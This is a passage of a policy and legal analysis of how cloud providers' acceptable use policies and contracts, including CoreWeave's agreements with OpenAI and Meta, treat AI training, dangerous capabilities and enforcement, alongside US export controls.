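Google Colab's deepfake ban probably still stands. The November 2025 version of Colab's *Frequently Asked Questions* still had a section on activities that Google forbids on all of Colab's managed machines, with the same introduction as before. Terms that Google (2024) published in May 2024 make Colab's users agree to the restrictions in the FAQ, so they are part of the contract.

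The ban was meant to cover only Colab. Google directs people who want guaranteed resources without Colab's usage limits to its paid cloud, and The Decoder noted that many other companies rent out powerful GPUs fairly cheaply. Google Cloud's general AUP forbids distributing explicit images of people without their consent, but not training a face-swapping model. If Google did act partly on ethical grounds, it applied them to a service for students and hobbyists but not to its main cloud business.

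### Microsoft's rules on voices and safety filters

Microsoft's Code of Conduct sets stricter conditions for customers who build apps that let members of the public train synthetic versions of their own voices. Each user must first record a consent statement that Microsoft supplies. Microsoft can then compare this recording with the training recordings to confirm that the same person is speaking.

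The app must also give users a new script to read each time they record training data, and prevent them from using existing recordings. This makes it hard to clone a politician's voice from old speeches, or a relative's from a voicemail. Users may copy only their own voice, and must be able to withdraw it later from both the training data and the model.

These conditions come closest in the terms to what a safety rule on training would need. They take effect before the model exists, even if the customer only wants to narrate an audiobook. Microsoft can check them against a recording without having to trust the customer.

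These steps work because matching voices is a simple test, and the speaker's consent deals with most of the harm that Microsoft is worried about. Nothing comparable exists for a model that is learning virology, because no single person's consent would make it safe and a tester can't compare it with a sample of the danger. Microsoft also runs the service that trains the voice model, so it can refuse to start the training. A customer who installed open-source voice-cloning software on a rented GPU could skip every step, and the Code most likely would not apply.

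The Code's exception for safety work permits some training. For example, a company that wants to block terrorist recruitment posts needs a large collection of them to train its filter, and the Code would normally prohibit handling that material with Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft allows it if safety work is the customer's sole purpose and any resulting safety systems are for the customer's own use. The exception also covers testing Microsoft's generative AI within Microsoft's penetration testing rules. Customers may use any resulting harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting.

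The same posts could also train a model to write recruitment material. The permitted project differs from the forbidden one only in the customer's purpose and how it uses the result. The Code has no special check for this, so Microsoft would have to rely on its general abuse monitoring or on someone reporting the problem.

Any rule against training dangerous models would need an exception like this, because safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave to see whether they can detect or correct the misbehavior. Microsoft's wording would first need to be broadened, because "for the customer's use" seems to leave out a company that trains safety filters to sell to others.

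### Cryptocurrency mining

AWS's Responsible AI Policy probably does not apply to a customer who rents plain EC2 machines. But the part of the AWS Service Terms that covers every service, including EC2, forbids customers to mine cryptocurrency or to let their own users do it, with no exceptions.

Bans on cryptocurrency mining restrict a type of computation rather than a type of content. In a currency such as Bitcoin, the miner combines a batch of transactions with an arbitrary number and runs them through a hash function, which outputs what looks like a random 256-bit number. If the output is below a target T, the miner wins new coins. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again, needing about 2²⁵⁶/T attempts on average. A provider that bans mining does not have to ask what the customer wants the money for, and a training restriction likewise applies regardless of the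 customer's intentions.

Colab forbids cryptocurrency mining for both paying and non-paying users. CoreWeave allows it only with "explicit written permission" and classifies it as network abuse, along with flooding attacks and running Tor exit nodes. Nebius defines mining as using its platform's resources to create cryptocurrency, and can suspend miners immediately and without notice.

The bans protect the providers themselves. Mining on rented machines rarely earns back the rent, so it appeals mostly to people using a stolen card, a hijacked account or free credit. Elsewhere in its policy, Nebius reserves the right to block gaming sites and "bitcoin taps" if it believes they may lead customers to misuse a trial grant or credit limit, which suggests it has this kind of abuse in mind.

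Miners are also fairly easy to catch because they run the same calculation at a constant load for days, often with well-known software that reports to a known group of servers. Nebius may take any technical or organisational measures to limit mining. After a breach of any of its rules, it may also copy the working memory of a customer's virtual machines to find out what happened. This is a significant power over customers who train AI, since the memory could contain their data or even parts of the model. CoreWeave only reserves the right to investigate suspected breaches, without promising to do so.

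The bans on cryptocurrency mining are a good precedent for drafting a rule on training. CoreWeave could replace "mining any cryptocurrency" in its mining clause with "training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP" and have a workable one-line training restriction. The bans also count against the idea that a company renting out raw compute must stay indifferent to what its customers compute, since providers already care when the computation costs them money.

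The economics are much less encouraging. A provider gives up little revenue by refusing miners, but training is one of the main reasons customers rent GPUs. It can ban all mining, whereas it would have to allow most training and find the few dangerous runs. Mistaken suspensions would also cost more. A miner loses a little income, while a developer whose training run stops on thousands of GPUs may lose millions of dollars and switch providers. Providers also have a strong reason to look for miners, because they are left with the unpaid bills of any they miss, but a dangerous model would mostly harm third parties.

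Requiring permission, as CoreWeave does for mining, would ease some of these problems. With a high enough threshold, the rule would affect only a few customers, whom the provider's sales staff probably already know. But it would miss Customer B, whose fine-tuning run on virus data might be no larger than hundreds of others that week.

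## Why providers write rules for uses and not for training

Cloud providers rarely give reasons for their terms, so most explanations for the gap in rules on training are inferred from documents that companies wrote for other purposes, such as safety statements, help pages and letters about proposed regulation. The most likely explanation is that providers already had a kind of policy that suited their legal exposure, and extended it to AI. They then had little reason to add rules on training, which would cost them money and reduce customers' trust while mainly benefiting people outside the contract.

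### A form of policy older than AI

Libraries, websites and internet companies used acceptable use policies (AUPs) long before AI was a commercial product. They worried about what people stored on their machines or sent through them, such as spam, illegal images or attacks on other networks. The AUPs of AWS and CoreWeave, both from 2021, still mostly list misuses of this kind.

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its written answers for the British government's summit that November, Amazon says it published its Responsible AI Policy "to supplement" its Acceptable Use Policy. It lists the Responsible AI Policy's prohibitions under a question about misinformation, deception and how to identify AI-generated material. In response to another question, about when it would consider it unsafe to continue deploying or developing a model, Amazon described how it tested its own Titan models and did not mention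 models that customers train. At least in 2023, Amazon presented its customer rules mainly as a response to harmful content and discussed dangerous capabilities only as an issue for its own models. The seven prohibitions it listed match those in the January 2025 version of the policy.

This history explains Amazon's terms better than Microsoft's. The old form may explain where Microsoft's terms started, but Microsoft reworked its AUP in May and June 2026 without adding a rule on training, even though dangerous capabilities were already a standard topic in AI policy by then.

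### The same habit among model developers

Companies that make models also write rules mainly about how the models are used. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. For each developer, Klyman looked for binding restrictions in the terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, then in any separate document that these incorporated. Klyman listed every distinct prohibited use and marked which policies named it, producing a grid of 30 developers and 127 prohibited uses as of April 2024.

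Of the 30 developers, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, the two most common prohibitions. Child abuse material appeared in 21 policies and weapons in only seven. Six developers forbade training on their models' outputs, and another 16 forbade building a competing service, which Klyman thinks covers such training. So 22 developers restricted training in a way that protected their own business, about three times as many as mentioned weapons.

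Klyman credited a policy with a category only if it used nearly identical wording, so a general ban on illegal content, which all 30 policies had, does not count as a ban on weapons. Some classifications are debatable. Klyman's shorter, preliminary account names six developers that prohibit weapons-related content, and the full paper adds Amazon, whose Responsible AI Policy mentions weapons only to forbid lethal functions without human control. The study covers the policies' public wording, not enforcement or private contracts. The 30 also exclude developers with no use policy. Klyman cites Microsoft as an example because it released its Phi-2 model under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use.

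The figures are also more than two years old. METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a later comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but it does not update Klyman's counts because it covers the frameworks in which developers say how they will handle dangerous capabilities in their own models.

The study is only moderate evidence about cloud providers, because a company whose customers mostly run finished models would naturally write rules about use. The 12 developers in the sample that let people download their models are a closer comparison, since anyone can train those models further. Their policies prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for closed developers, although the variation within each group was much larger than this difference. Klyman suggests several reasons for the difference, including that a ban may be less of a burden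 to a developer that usually cannot enforce it.

That last reason could apply to raw compute too, although this is speculation. A provider that never looks at what its customers run commits to very little by banning disinformation. A rule on very large training runs would apply to a few well-known companies, and journalists could ask the provider whether it had enforced the rule.

### Legal liability

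Heim and colleagues note that laws on child sexual abuse material require compute providers to detect and report it, and that laws against terrorism and extremism may require them to monitor and restrict harmful content. These laws give providers a reason to ban such material in their contracts, because a ban lets them remove it and blame the customer. When providers wrote most of these terms, few laws gave them a comparable reason to ask what a customer was training.

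Klyman finds a similar pattern among model developers. More than 40 of the 127 prohibited uses concern potentially illegal content, which Klyman attributes partly to developers wanting to reduce their liability. Klyman also argues that use policies shift responsibility for risky uses from the company that makes or distributes a technology to its users. For example, Meta's Llama licences require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model.

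But liability doesn't explain every ban. In Klyman's sample, more developers prohibited misinformation, much of which is legal, than child abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to legal risk. Microsoft's ban on erotic and romantic chatbots seems to be an example, since such chatbots are mostly legal.

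Concern for their reputation might also explain why providers write rules for uses and not for training. A deepfake of a politician can, within hours, embarrass the company whose service produced it. If someone misuses a model two years after it was trained, on other machines, few people will ask where its developer rented the GPUs. No provider gives this reason, but it fits what the policies cover and omit.

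### Who is responsible for a customer's model

Cloud providers have long divided security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the building, the hardware and the software it runs, and the customer secures whatever it installs on top. If a customer leaves its database open to the internet, the customer is responsible.

Microsoft applies the same division to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence overview* says that on raw compute and managed platforms, "customers own the design and implementation of AI models and applications" and are accountable for the safety systems in their applications. Elsewhere, however, Microsoft says it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration on managed platforms. When a customer pretrains a model on rented machines, Microsoft clearly assigns responsibility for the model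 to the customer.

There is a sensible argument for writing rules for uses and not for training. The party that controls something is usually best placed to make it safe, and a company that trains a large model knows its data, test results and plans, while its cloud provider knows only the size of the bill and a few technical measurements. If Microsoft approved the training plan for Customer A, the developer of the very large general model, Microsoft might take on some legal responsibility for a model it could not properly assess. Many of the largest developers also have their own safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

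These frameworks do not fully replace a condition in the contract, partly because a customer without a framework can rent the same machines. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also says that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth" and that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes the final decision.

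The shared responsibility model is a good reason for a provider not to do safety work itself, but a much weaker reason not to require it from customers, because a provider can make customers responsible for their models and still set conditions. AWS already requires risk assessments from customers who use its AI services for decisions such as hiring. It could likewise require developers to test their own models for biological capabilities, without designing or running the tests itself.

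Microsoft also does not say that this division is why its AUP omits training. This is a fairly safe inference, since both documents leave responsibility for the model to the customer.

### Customers' demand for confidentiality

Confidentiality is the best-documented reason, because the cloud industry argued it in writing to the US government. In 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department received 522 comments, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) by the law firm Akin Gump.

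Several business groups objected that providers do not have the information. USCBC's *Comment on BIS IaaS KYC Rules* (2024), from a council of American companies that do business with China, says that providers generally cannot see customers' workloads "for privacy and security reasons". CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), from a group of trade associations, makes much the same point about customers' training practices. SIIA's *Response to EO13984.EO14110 NPRM* (2024), from a software industry association, adds that the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits providers from disclosing customers' communications or records without lawful process.

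Confidentiality is also part of what providers sell. Amazon says that AWS does not access or use customers' content without their agreement, and that if a government demands that content, AWS will try to redirect the government to the customer. An AI developer's content may include an unreleased model worth billions of dollars, which the developer would be unlikely to store with a provider that inspected it at will.

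These objections are much stronger against a rule that depends on the provider reading code or training data than against one that requires customers to declare what they are training. The i2Coalition, a group of infrastructure companies, asked Commerce in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. A provider could put the same arrangement in its contract now. The customer would confirm that its training run was below a certain size, or that it had tested the model, and a false statement would breach the contract. Microsoft already asks customers to declare their purposes before it gives them access to a few restricted services. SIIA's objection based on the Stored Communications Act wouldn't apply, because it concerns what a provider discloses to others, not what it asks a customer.

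The trade groups were also commenting on a legal duty that many of their members did not want, so they had an interest in making it sound impractical. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could estimate the size and type of a large workload mostly from data they already hold. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a provider may know that a customer is running a huge training job without knowing what the model is learning.

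### Judging a model before it exists

A provider could also reasonably say that it does not know what to prohibit. In 2023, Amazon called the measurement of advanced models' capabilities "an evolving science". It said researchers still needed an agreed definition of a capability and a better understanding of how capabilities relate to risk, since a more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that it remained uncertain which capabilities would emerge and when.

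Under the Commerce proposal, according to USCBC, a provider would have had to know whether a transaction *could* result in a large model with capabilities that someone could use in malicious cyber activity. A provider can't tell that from an order for GPUs. *IaaS KYC RFI Response* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked Commerce to explain more fully how training leads to malicious use. It suggested that the department might target malicious activity more precisely by looking for deployed models on cloud platforms, if the technology allowed.

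CSET's point is the best argument on the merits for regulating use, because it does not depend on what is convenient for providers. The argument works well if the attacker runs the model on the same cloud, but not if the attacker runs a copy elsewhere. CSET was responding to a proposal about cyberattacks specifically, and it asked Commerce to name any other threats it had in mind.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, was willing to accept a simpler test. It suggested that Commerce apply the reporting rule only to foreign customers who used a very large, defined amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold would miss Customer B's small run on virus data, but providers and customers would know when the rule applied.

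Amazon, Microsoft and Google also publish safety frameworks for their own most advanced models, with rules based on what a model can do. These frameworks cover the dangers that their cloud policies leave out. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It classifies a model as high-risk if, for example, the model gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known CBRN weapon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also set thresholds for mass-casualty weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research.

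| | Microsoft, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company tests | During and after pretraining, after later training, before deployment, then at least every six months | At various checkpoints, with a full assessment before the first external deployment | During training and before deployment |
| What could stop further development | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Inadequate security for a model that has reached a capability threshold | No stated condition; only deployment depends on safeguards |
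| Whose models | Microsoft's own, and others' models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes | Google's own | Amazon's own |
| Closest point to customers' training | A new assessment if a change such as allowing fine-tuning materially alters a model's risk | None stated for models that customers train | Training Amazon's models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers |

Only Microsoft promises in general terms to pause development as well as deployment. Google DeepMind requires adequate security for the model's parameters before further development, but it says safeguards against misuse are necessary only for external deployment. Google can also accept a lower level of security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Amazon tests during training but promises only to withhold a dangerous model from deployment.

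None of the three frameworks sets conditions for a model that a customer trains for itself. Microsoft's comes closest because it covers other companies' models, but only if Microsoft fine-tunes them using more than a third as much computing as the original training. For the model in the earlier example, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Customer B's fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 33,000 times less, so it would fall below the threshold even if Microsoft applied this test to customers. Amazon limits its framework to "frontier models developed by Amazon", which most naturally excludes models that customers build with Nova Forge.

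Microsoft's framework also helps interpret the clause that looked most like a ban on dangerous training, the Code of Conduct's restriction on using AI services in any manner that "can inflict harm". When discussing manipulation, Microsoft summarises the rule as a ban on using its generative AI services "to inflict harm". This loose summary is not a formal interpretation, but its wording suggests that the rule covers harmful use rather than creating a model that might later cause harm.

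The frameworks weaken the claim that nobody can write conditions before a model is finished, but they do not show that a cloud provider could apply those conditions to a customer. Microsoft can test its own half-trained model because it has the model, the engineers and permission. To test a customer's model, it would need the customer to run the tests and report the results, or to give someone else access to the model.

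Google DeepMind also says that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, which is in tension with Google Cloud's terms. It takes other companies' weaker safeguards into account when deciding how much risk its own model adds. So if a Google Cloud customer trained an equally capable model and released it with few safeguards, Google might have grounds to relax its own. Google Cloud could ask its largest customers for comparable security, which would spread the standard that Google says the industry needs. But developers could move to another provider, so Google alone could not make that standard universal.

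### Large customers and rival developers

Revenue is an obvious motive, though none of these companies is likely to put it in writing. Heim and colleagues want providers to oversee customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. CoreWeave in particular depends on very large contracts with a few AI companies. A provider that imposed a new condition on such a customer would risk losing it to a competitor that didn't.

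Revenue explains the lack of a rule for Customer A much better than for Customer B. B's fine-tuning run brings in very little, and a provider could require approval for training on dangerous pathogen data without troubling its largest customers. No provider does, which suggests that money is only part of the explanation. For smaller runs, the more likely reasons are that providers cannot easily recognise them and have never treated biology as their concern.

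A more serious objection to a training rule is the conflict of interest for cloud providers that also develop AI models. Google Cloud rents machines to Anthropic while Google develops Gemini. Amazon, which also supplies Anthropic, describes itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI" in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported in July that Amazon was winding down work on several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier-model effort.

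If Amazon had to approve Anthropic's training plans, it could learn when its rival's next model was due, how large it was and where it did badly in safety tests. It could also delay the model by asking for another test. Even a fair decision would look suspicious if Amazon released a competing model the following month. A developer might respond by disclosing less, which would weaken the safety review. A cautious competition lawyer would surely raise these concerns, but they are an inference from the companies' positions. The companies have not given them as reasons for their terms.

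Regulators were already concerned about these relationships. Heim and colleagues mention an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and an investigation by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. They expect oversight by compute providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would cover few providers and only very large workloads. That is reassuring for the cloud market as a whole, but less so for the developers affected, who are often the provider's direct rivals.

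The conflict matters more when the provider has more discretion. If Google could reject any training run it considered unsafe, Anthropic would have good reason to object. Google would have less room for abuse if the limit were published and applied equally to Gemini, or if an independent body saw the test results and told Google only whether the customer had passed. Heim and colleagues also want their proposed oversight to cover AI companies' internal computing, so that a company could not escape it by training in its own data centres.

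The hyperscalers restrict rivals when it suits them despite the conflict, as their clauses on training with model outputs show. This weakens the argument that providers must not interfere in their competitors' training, but it also shows why those competitors might not trust them with more power. CoreWeave and Nebius have much less of a conflict, yet they also have no general rule on dangerous training.

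## What a provider may do when a customer breaks the terms

The wording of an AUP matters only as far as the rest of the contract lets the provider act on a breach. To stop a forbidden training run, the provider needs to be able to find out about it and have the right to switch off the machines or end the contract. AWS, Google and CoreWeave have most of these powers under their standard terms. CoreWeave gave up nearly all of them in a contract it signed with OpenAI in May 2025. That contract is one of the few between a cloud provider and a leading AI developer that outsiders can read.

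### Standard terms

AWS can suspend a customer immediately, on notice, for a material breach of the Customer Agreement. Even without a breach, it can suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. AWS could plausibly rely on either ground to suspend a customer who was training a model to break into banks' computers, even though its AUP does not mention AI.

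AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It could drop Customer A, the invented developer of a very large general model, without showing that A broke a rule. But if A's training run had three weeks left, A could finish it. After the notice period, A would have another 30 days to copy out the model, provided it had paid its bills. AWS does not promise this extra time when it terminates for cause. It can terminate for cause immediately if it had grounds to suspend the customer and the problem cannot be fixed.

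AWS has less power to find out what a customer is training. It promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to run the services or comply with the law, and makes no explicit exception for suspected breaches of the AUP. But the AWS Service Terms require customers to provide information about their content when AWS reasonably asks for it to check compliance. This duty covers rented GPUs, while the similar one in the Responsible AI Policy does not. AWS could ask A about its model, and A would breach the contract if it refused a reasonable request.

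Google Cloud reserves a broader right to investigate, which includes reviewing a customer's applications and data for potential AUP violations. If Google finds one, it asks the customer to correct it and may suspend the customer after 24 hours. But Google may also suspend a customer immediately for breaching a separate list of restrictions, one of which prohibits violating the AUP, so the customer may not get the 24 hours.

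The same list bans cryptocurrency mining without Google's written approval. It also bans "High Risk Activities", meaning uses where the services, or their failure, would reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Google gives weaponry as an example, so its main terms go further on weapons than its AUP, which mentions weapons only for Google Maps Platform. The ban would cover a customer building a weapon, but probably not an honest developer whose model somebody might later misuse, because Google would need to show that harm was the expected result. If Google wanted to restrict training, this list would be a good place for the rule, because Google could then immediately suspend a customer who broke it.

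Google monitors hosted models more closely than rented machines. In October 2024, it added a clause on generative AI safety and abuse, according to Google Cloud's summary of changes. Google uses automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services, and may log a customer's prompts to decide whether a violation occurred. The clause does not cover training on rented GPUs.

Google can end its cloud agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. To end it for a material breach, Google used to have to give the customer 30 days to fix the problem first. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms, found that Google added an exception in September for breaches that it reasonably determines cannot be fixed. The exception could apply to a customer that has published a dangerous model's parameters, because the customer cannot take them back.

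CoreWeave's standard terms give it the most discretion. It describes its acceptable use policy as "not exhaustive" and can act against uses the policy does not describe if it considers them within the policy's scope. If CoreWeave decides in good faith that a customer has violated the policy, even unintentionally, it may suspend or terminate the customer's service. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) also allows it to read any information it reasonably believes necessary to investigate a breach or protect public safety.

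Customers who reserve GPUs for a fixed term have little more protection. If they materially violate the terms, CoreWeave can suspend them immediately and cancel the order at the end of the month. It then charges for past use at on-demand rates, which are usually higher, and deducts that charge from any refund.

CoreWeave does not have to use any of these powers. It reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of which it has "actual knowledge", but says it has "no obligation" to do so. If this AUP banned training dangerous models, CoreWeave could stop a training run that broke the ban but would not have to look for such runs.

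### CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers bare-metal machines, on which the customer installs everything from the operating system up. The companies' chief executives signed it on 7 and 8 May 2025. CoreWeave filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission after redacting some passages.

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI defines the acceptable use policy (AUP) as the version attached to the contract. CoreWeave can normally change its AUP by posting a new version online, but OpenAI seems to have agreed only to the attached copy, so CoreWeave would probably need OpenAI's consent to add a training ban.

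**Suspension.** Under section 2(d), CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only because of a binding order from an authority, an outage that both companies have agreed to, an event outside CoreWeave's control, unpaid fees that OpenAI does not dispute, or a request from OpenAI. The last two grounds are set out elsewhere in the contract. Breaking the AUP is not a ground for suspension.

Section 3(a) requires OpenAI to follow the acceptable use policy, its order form and several other documents. The next sentence makes a material violation of the order form, or of most of the other documents, a material breach, which can lead to termination. That sentence does not list the acceptable use policy.

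**Access to data.** Under section 4(a), CoreWeave may access the data that OpenAI stores or creates on the machines only for narrow purposes, mainly to comply with the law, so it cannot read the data to check for AUP violations. This data would include the training data and the model. Section 4(d) adds that CoreWeave has no obligation "(or right)" to assess the data for information subject to specific legal requirements, while CoreWeave's standard terms disclaim only the obligation. The added words concern those legal requirements, not the AUP.

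Section 4(i) limits CoreWeave to usage statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and how much of the machines' capacity is in use. Those statistics must not reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave can therefore see that thousands of GPUs are busy, but it is doubtful whether it may use this to estimate the size of a training run, because OpenAI would surely consider the size of an unreleased model's run confidential.

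CoreWeave's standard AUP requires written consent for security or malware research, but section 4(b) treats such research as OpenAI's right, as long as OpenAI takes precautions and gives CoreWeave the results. Unless the attached AUP kept the consent rule, OpenAI could apparently train a model to find software flaws without asking CoreWeave first.

Under Section 9(c), indemnification is CoreWeave's "sole remedy" if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or violates the acceptable use policy (AUP), and CoreWeave has no right to terminate for such use. Indemnification means that OpenAI defends CoreWeave against third-party lawsuits and covers the damages and costs. CoreWeave redacted the list of covered claims, but the liability section shows that it includes claims over unlawful use and AUP violations, which are exempt from the contract's general cap on damages.

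The indemnity therefore gives OpenAI a financial reason to follow the AUP, since a serious claim could be very expensive. But it helps CoreWeave only once somebody brings a claim, and there would probably be no claim if OpenAI trained a model in breach of the AUP and nobody had yet suffered any harm. On a plain reading, section 9(c) also prevents CoreWeave from asking a court to order OpenAI to stop.

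**Termination.** CoreWeave can still terminate for some other material breach, such as not paying, but OpenAI first gets time to fix the problem. After termination, CoreWeave must generally keep providing the service for a transition period. CoreWeave redacted the length of both periods, so it is unclear how much training OpenAI could complete before the service ends.

Neither company has explained why the contract includes these terms. OpenAI presumably did not want a supplier to be able to stop an expensive training run over a disputed reading of a vague rule, such as CoreWeave's clause on risks to public health. CoreWeave may have accepted the restrictions because it wanted the business, and the uncapped indemnity protects it from some of the cost of OpenAI's conduct.

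The published contract leaves some doubt about CoreWeave's rights. The filing gives only the title of the AUP exhibit, and exhibits override the main text where they conflict. CoreWeave's public AUP has its own suspension and termination clause. If the attached version has one too, CoreWeave could argue that the clause overrides section 2(d). That would probably fail, because section 9(c) applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", and the agreement includes its exhibits. CoreWeave might have a stronger case for termination if the same conduct also breached another part of the contract, since section 9(c) preserves the right to terminate under the contract's other terms. The redacted passages could also affect these rights.

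### CoreWeave's contract with Meta

CoreWeave and Meta signed their *Master Services Agreement* in December 2023, and it became public in 2025. It gives CoreWeave more power than the OpenAI contract does. Any use that violates the AUP is a breach, and Meta has no equivalent of OpenAI's protection from termination. The agreement also defines the AUP by its web address and attaches a copy of the then-current version, so CoreWeave has a better argument that later changes bind Meta.

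To terminate for a breach, however, CoreWeave must give written notice that the breach is material, and Meta must fail to fix it within a period whose length CoreWeave redacted. New York law governs the contract, and courts there generally treat a breach as material only if it goes to the root of the agreement. Breaking a training ban meant to prevent mass casualties would be more likely to meet that test than breaking a rule on spam, though Meta could dispute it. Meta could also keep training for most of the notice period, then stop and argue that it had fixed the breach.

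The rest of the termination clause favours CoreWeave. If CoreWeave terminates the contract over a breach that Meta has not fixed, Meta owes all the remaining fees on its orders, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by reselling the reserved servers or renting them to someone else. Under these terms CoreWeave would lose little by enforcing its rules, but it would have to collect a very large sum from Meta and would probably lose Meta's future business.

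CoreWeave's right to suspend Meta is less clear. The contract lists emergency maintenance, the security of CoreWeave's systems and demands from authorities as grounds for suspension. It does not expressly forbid suspension on other grounds, so CoreWeave could try to rely on the suspension clause in its AUP. Meta could reply that this contract's main text overrides the exhibits and does not list AUP violations as grounds for suspension.

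CoreWeave also has more freedom to monitor Meta's use of the service. It may collect usage statistics and use them for any internal business purpose, as long as they do not include Meta's stored data or identify Meta. But it has no general right to read the stored data to look for AUP violations.

| | CoreWeave's standard terms | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AUP applies | Latest posted version | Version at a web address, with a copy attached | Attached copy |
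| Suspension for an AUP violation | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Termination for an AUP violation | Yes | If the breach is material and Meta does not fix it in time | No |
| Reading data to check for a violation | Yes | No general right | No |

### Adding a training ban

If CoreWeave added a ban on training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to its public AUP, it could suspend a customer on standard terms the same day it learned of a breach. With Meta, it would first have to show that the new version applied and that the breach was material, then wait for the notice period to end. The ban would probably not bind OpenAI. Even if OpenAI agreed to add it to the attached AUP, CoreWeave could not stop a training run for breaking it.

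The companies could instead put the restriction in an order form. In the OpenAI contract, order forms override every other document, and materially violating an order form is a material breach. CoreWeave could then terminate if OpenAI did not fix the breach in time. For CoreWeave to be able to stop a training run immediately, the order form would also need to change the rules on suspension and the transition period. Order forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any already set conditions on training.

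These two contracts do not show what AWS, Microsoft or Google have agreed with their largest customers. Google's standard cloud terms do not apply to customers that have signed a separate offline version, as the biggest AI developers may well have. If the biggest developers' contracts resemble OpenAI's, providers have the least power over the customers with the largest training runs. They would have much more power over a customer like B, which fine-tunes a model on virus data and would probably be on standard terms, but they would be less likely to notice its training run.

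## How law brings training limits into cloud contracts

All five providers ban illegal use, so a legal limit on training also becomes a limit in their contracts. But few laws limit training, and the ones in force in the United States are export controls, which mainly concern customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

### From legal duty to contractual duty

In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS makes customers responsible for complying with the laws that apply to their use of its AI services, and gives the EU AI Act as an example. The Act binds the companies it covers whether or not AWS mentions it. The policy probably doesn't apply to EC2, but AWS's general terms still require customers and their content to comply with the law there.

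Breaking a law that forbids or conditions training is much more likely to breach a cloud contract than breaking one that requires disclosure. Suppose California required a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer trained such a model on AWS without a licence. The training would be illegal, and the developer would have used AWS to do it. Now suppose California required only a published safety report, and the developer never wrote one. The developer would have broken the law, but not obviously by using AWS, because the training itself was lawful. AWS could argue that the model is content that fails to comply with the law, but this argument seems weak while the model is unreleased.

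The provider also needs a remedy. AWS can suspend a customer whose use could expose AWS to liability, so it would not have to wait for a court to find that the customer broke the law. CoreWeave has fewer options with OpenAI, because its only remedy for unlawful use is indemnification, even if the training itself is illegal.

### The May 2025 statement on export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which American goods and technology need an export licence. On 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, explaining how existing "catch-all" controls apply to training. These controls can require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows it will be used for certain forbidden purposes.

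The statement covers training for, or on behalf of, parties with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter may need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them for such training. A cloud provider that already has the chips may need one before using them this way. Any "U.S. person" whose services may assist the training may also need one. AWS is an American company, so this last requirement could apply to it even if the Chinese customer's GPUs were in Virginia.

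In each case, the company must have "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that a Chinese customer is training a large model is not enough. Under the export regulations, weapons of mass destruction include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and military intelligence includes work for the intelligence or reconnaissance units of a country's armed forces.

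The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS therefore warns companies not to "self-blind" and expects them to watch for warning signs. If a provider limited what it may see by promising a Shanghai customer the kind of privacy that CoreWeave promised OpenAI, it might later have trouble convincing BIS that it hadn't deliberately avoided the facts.

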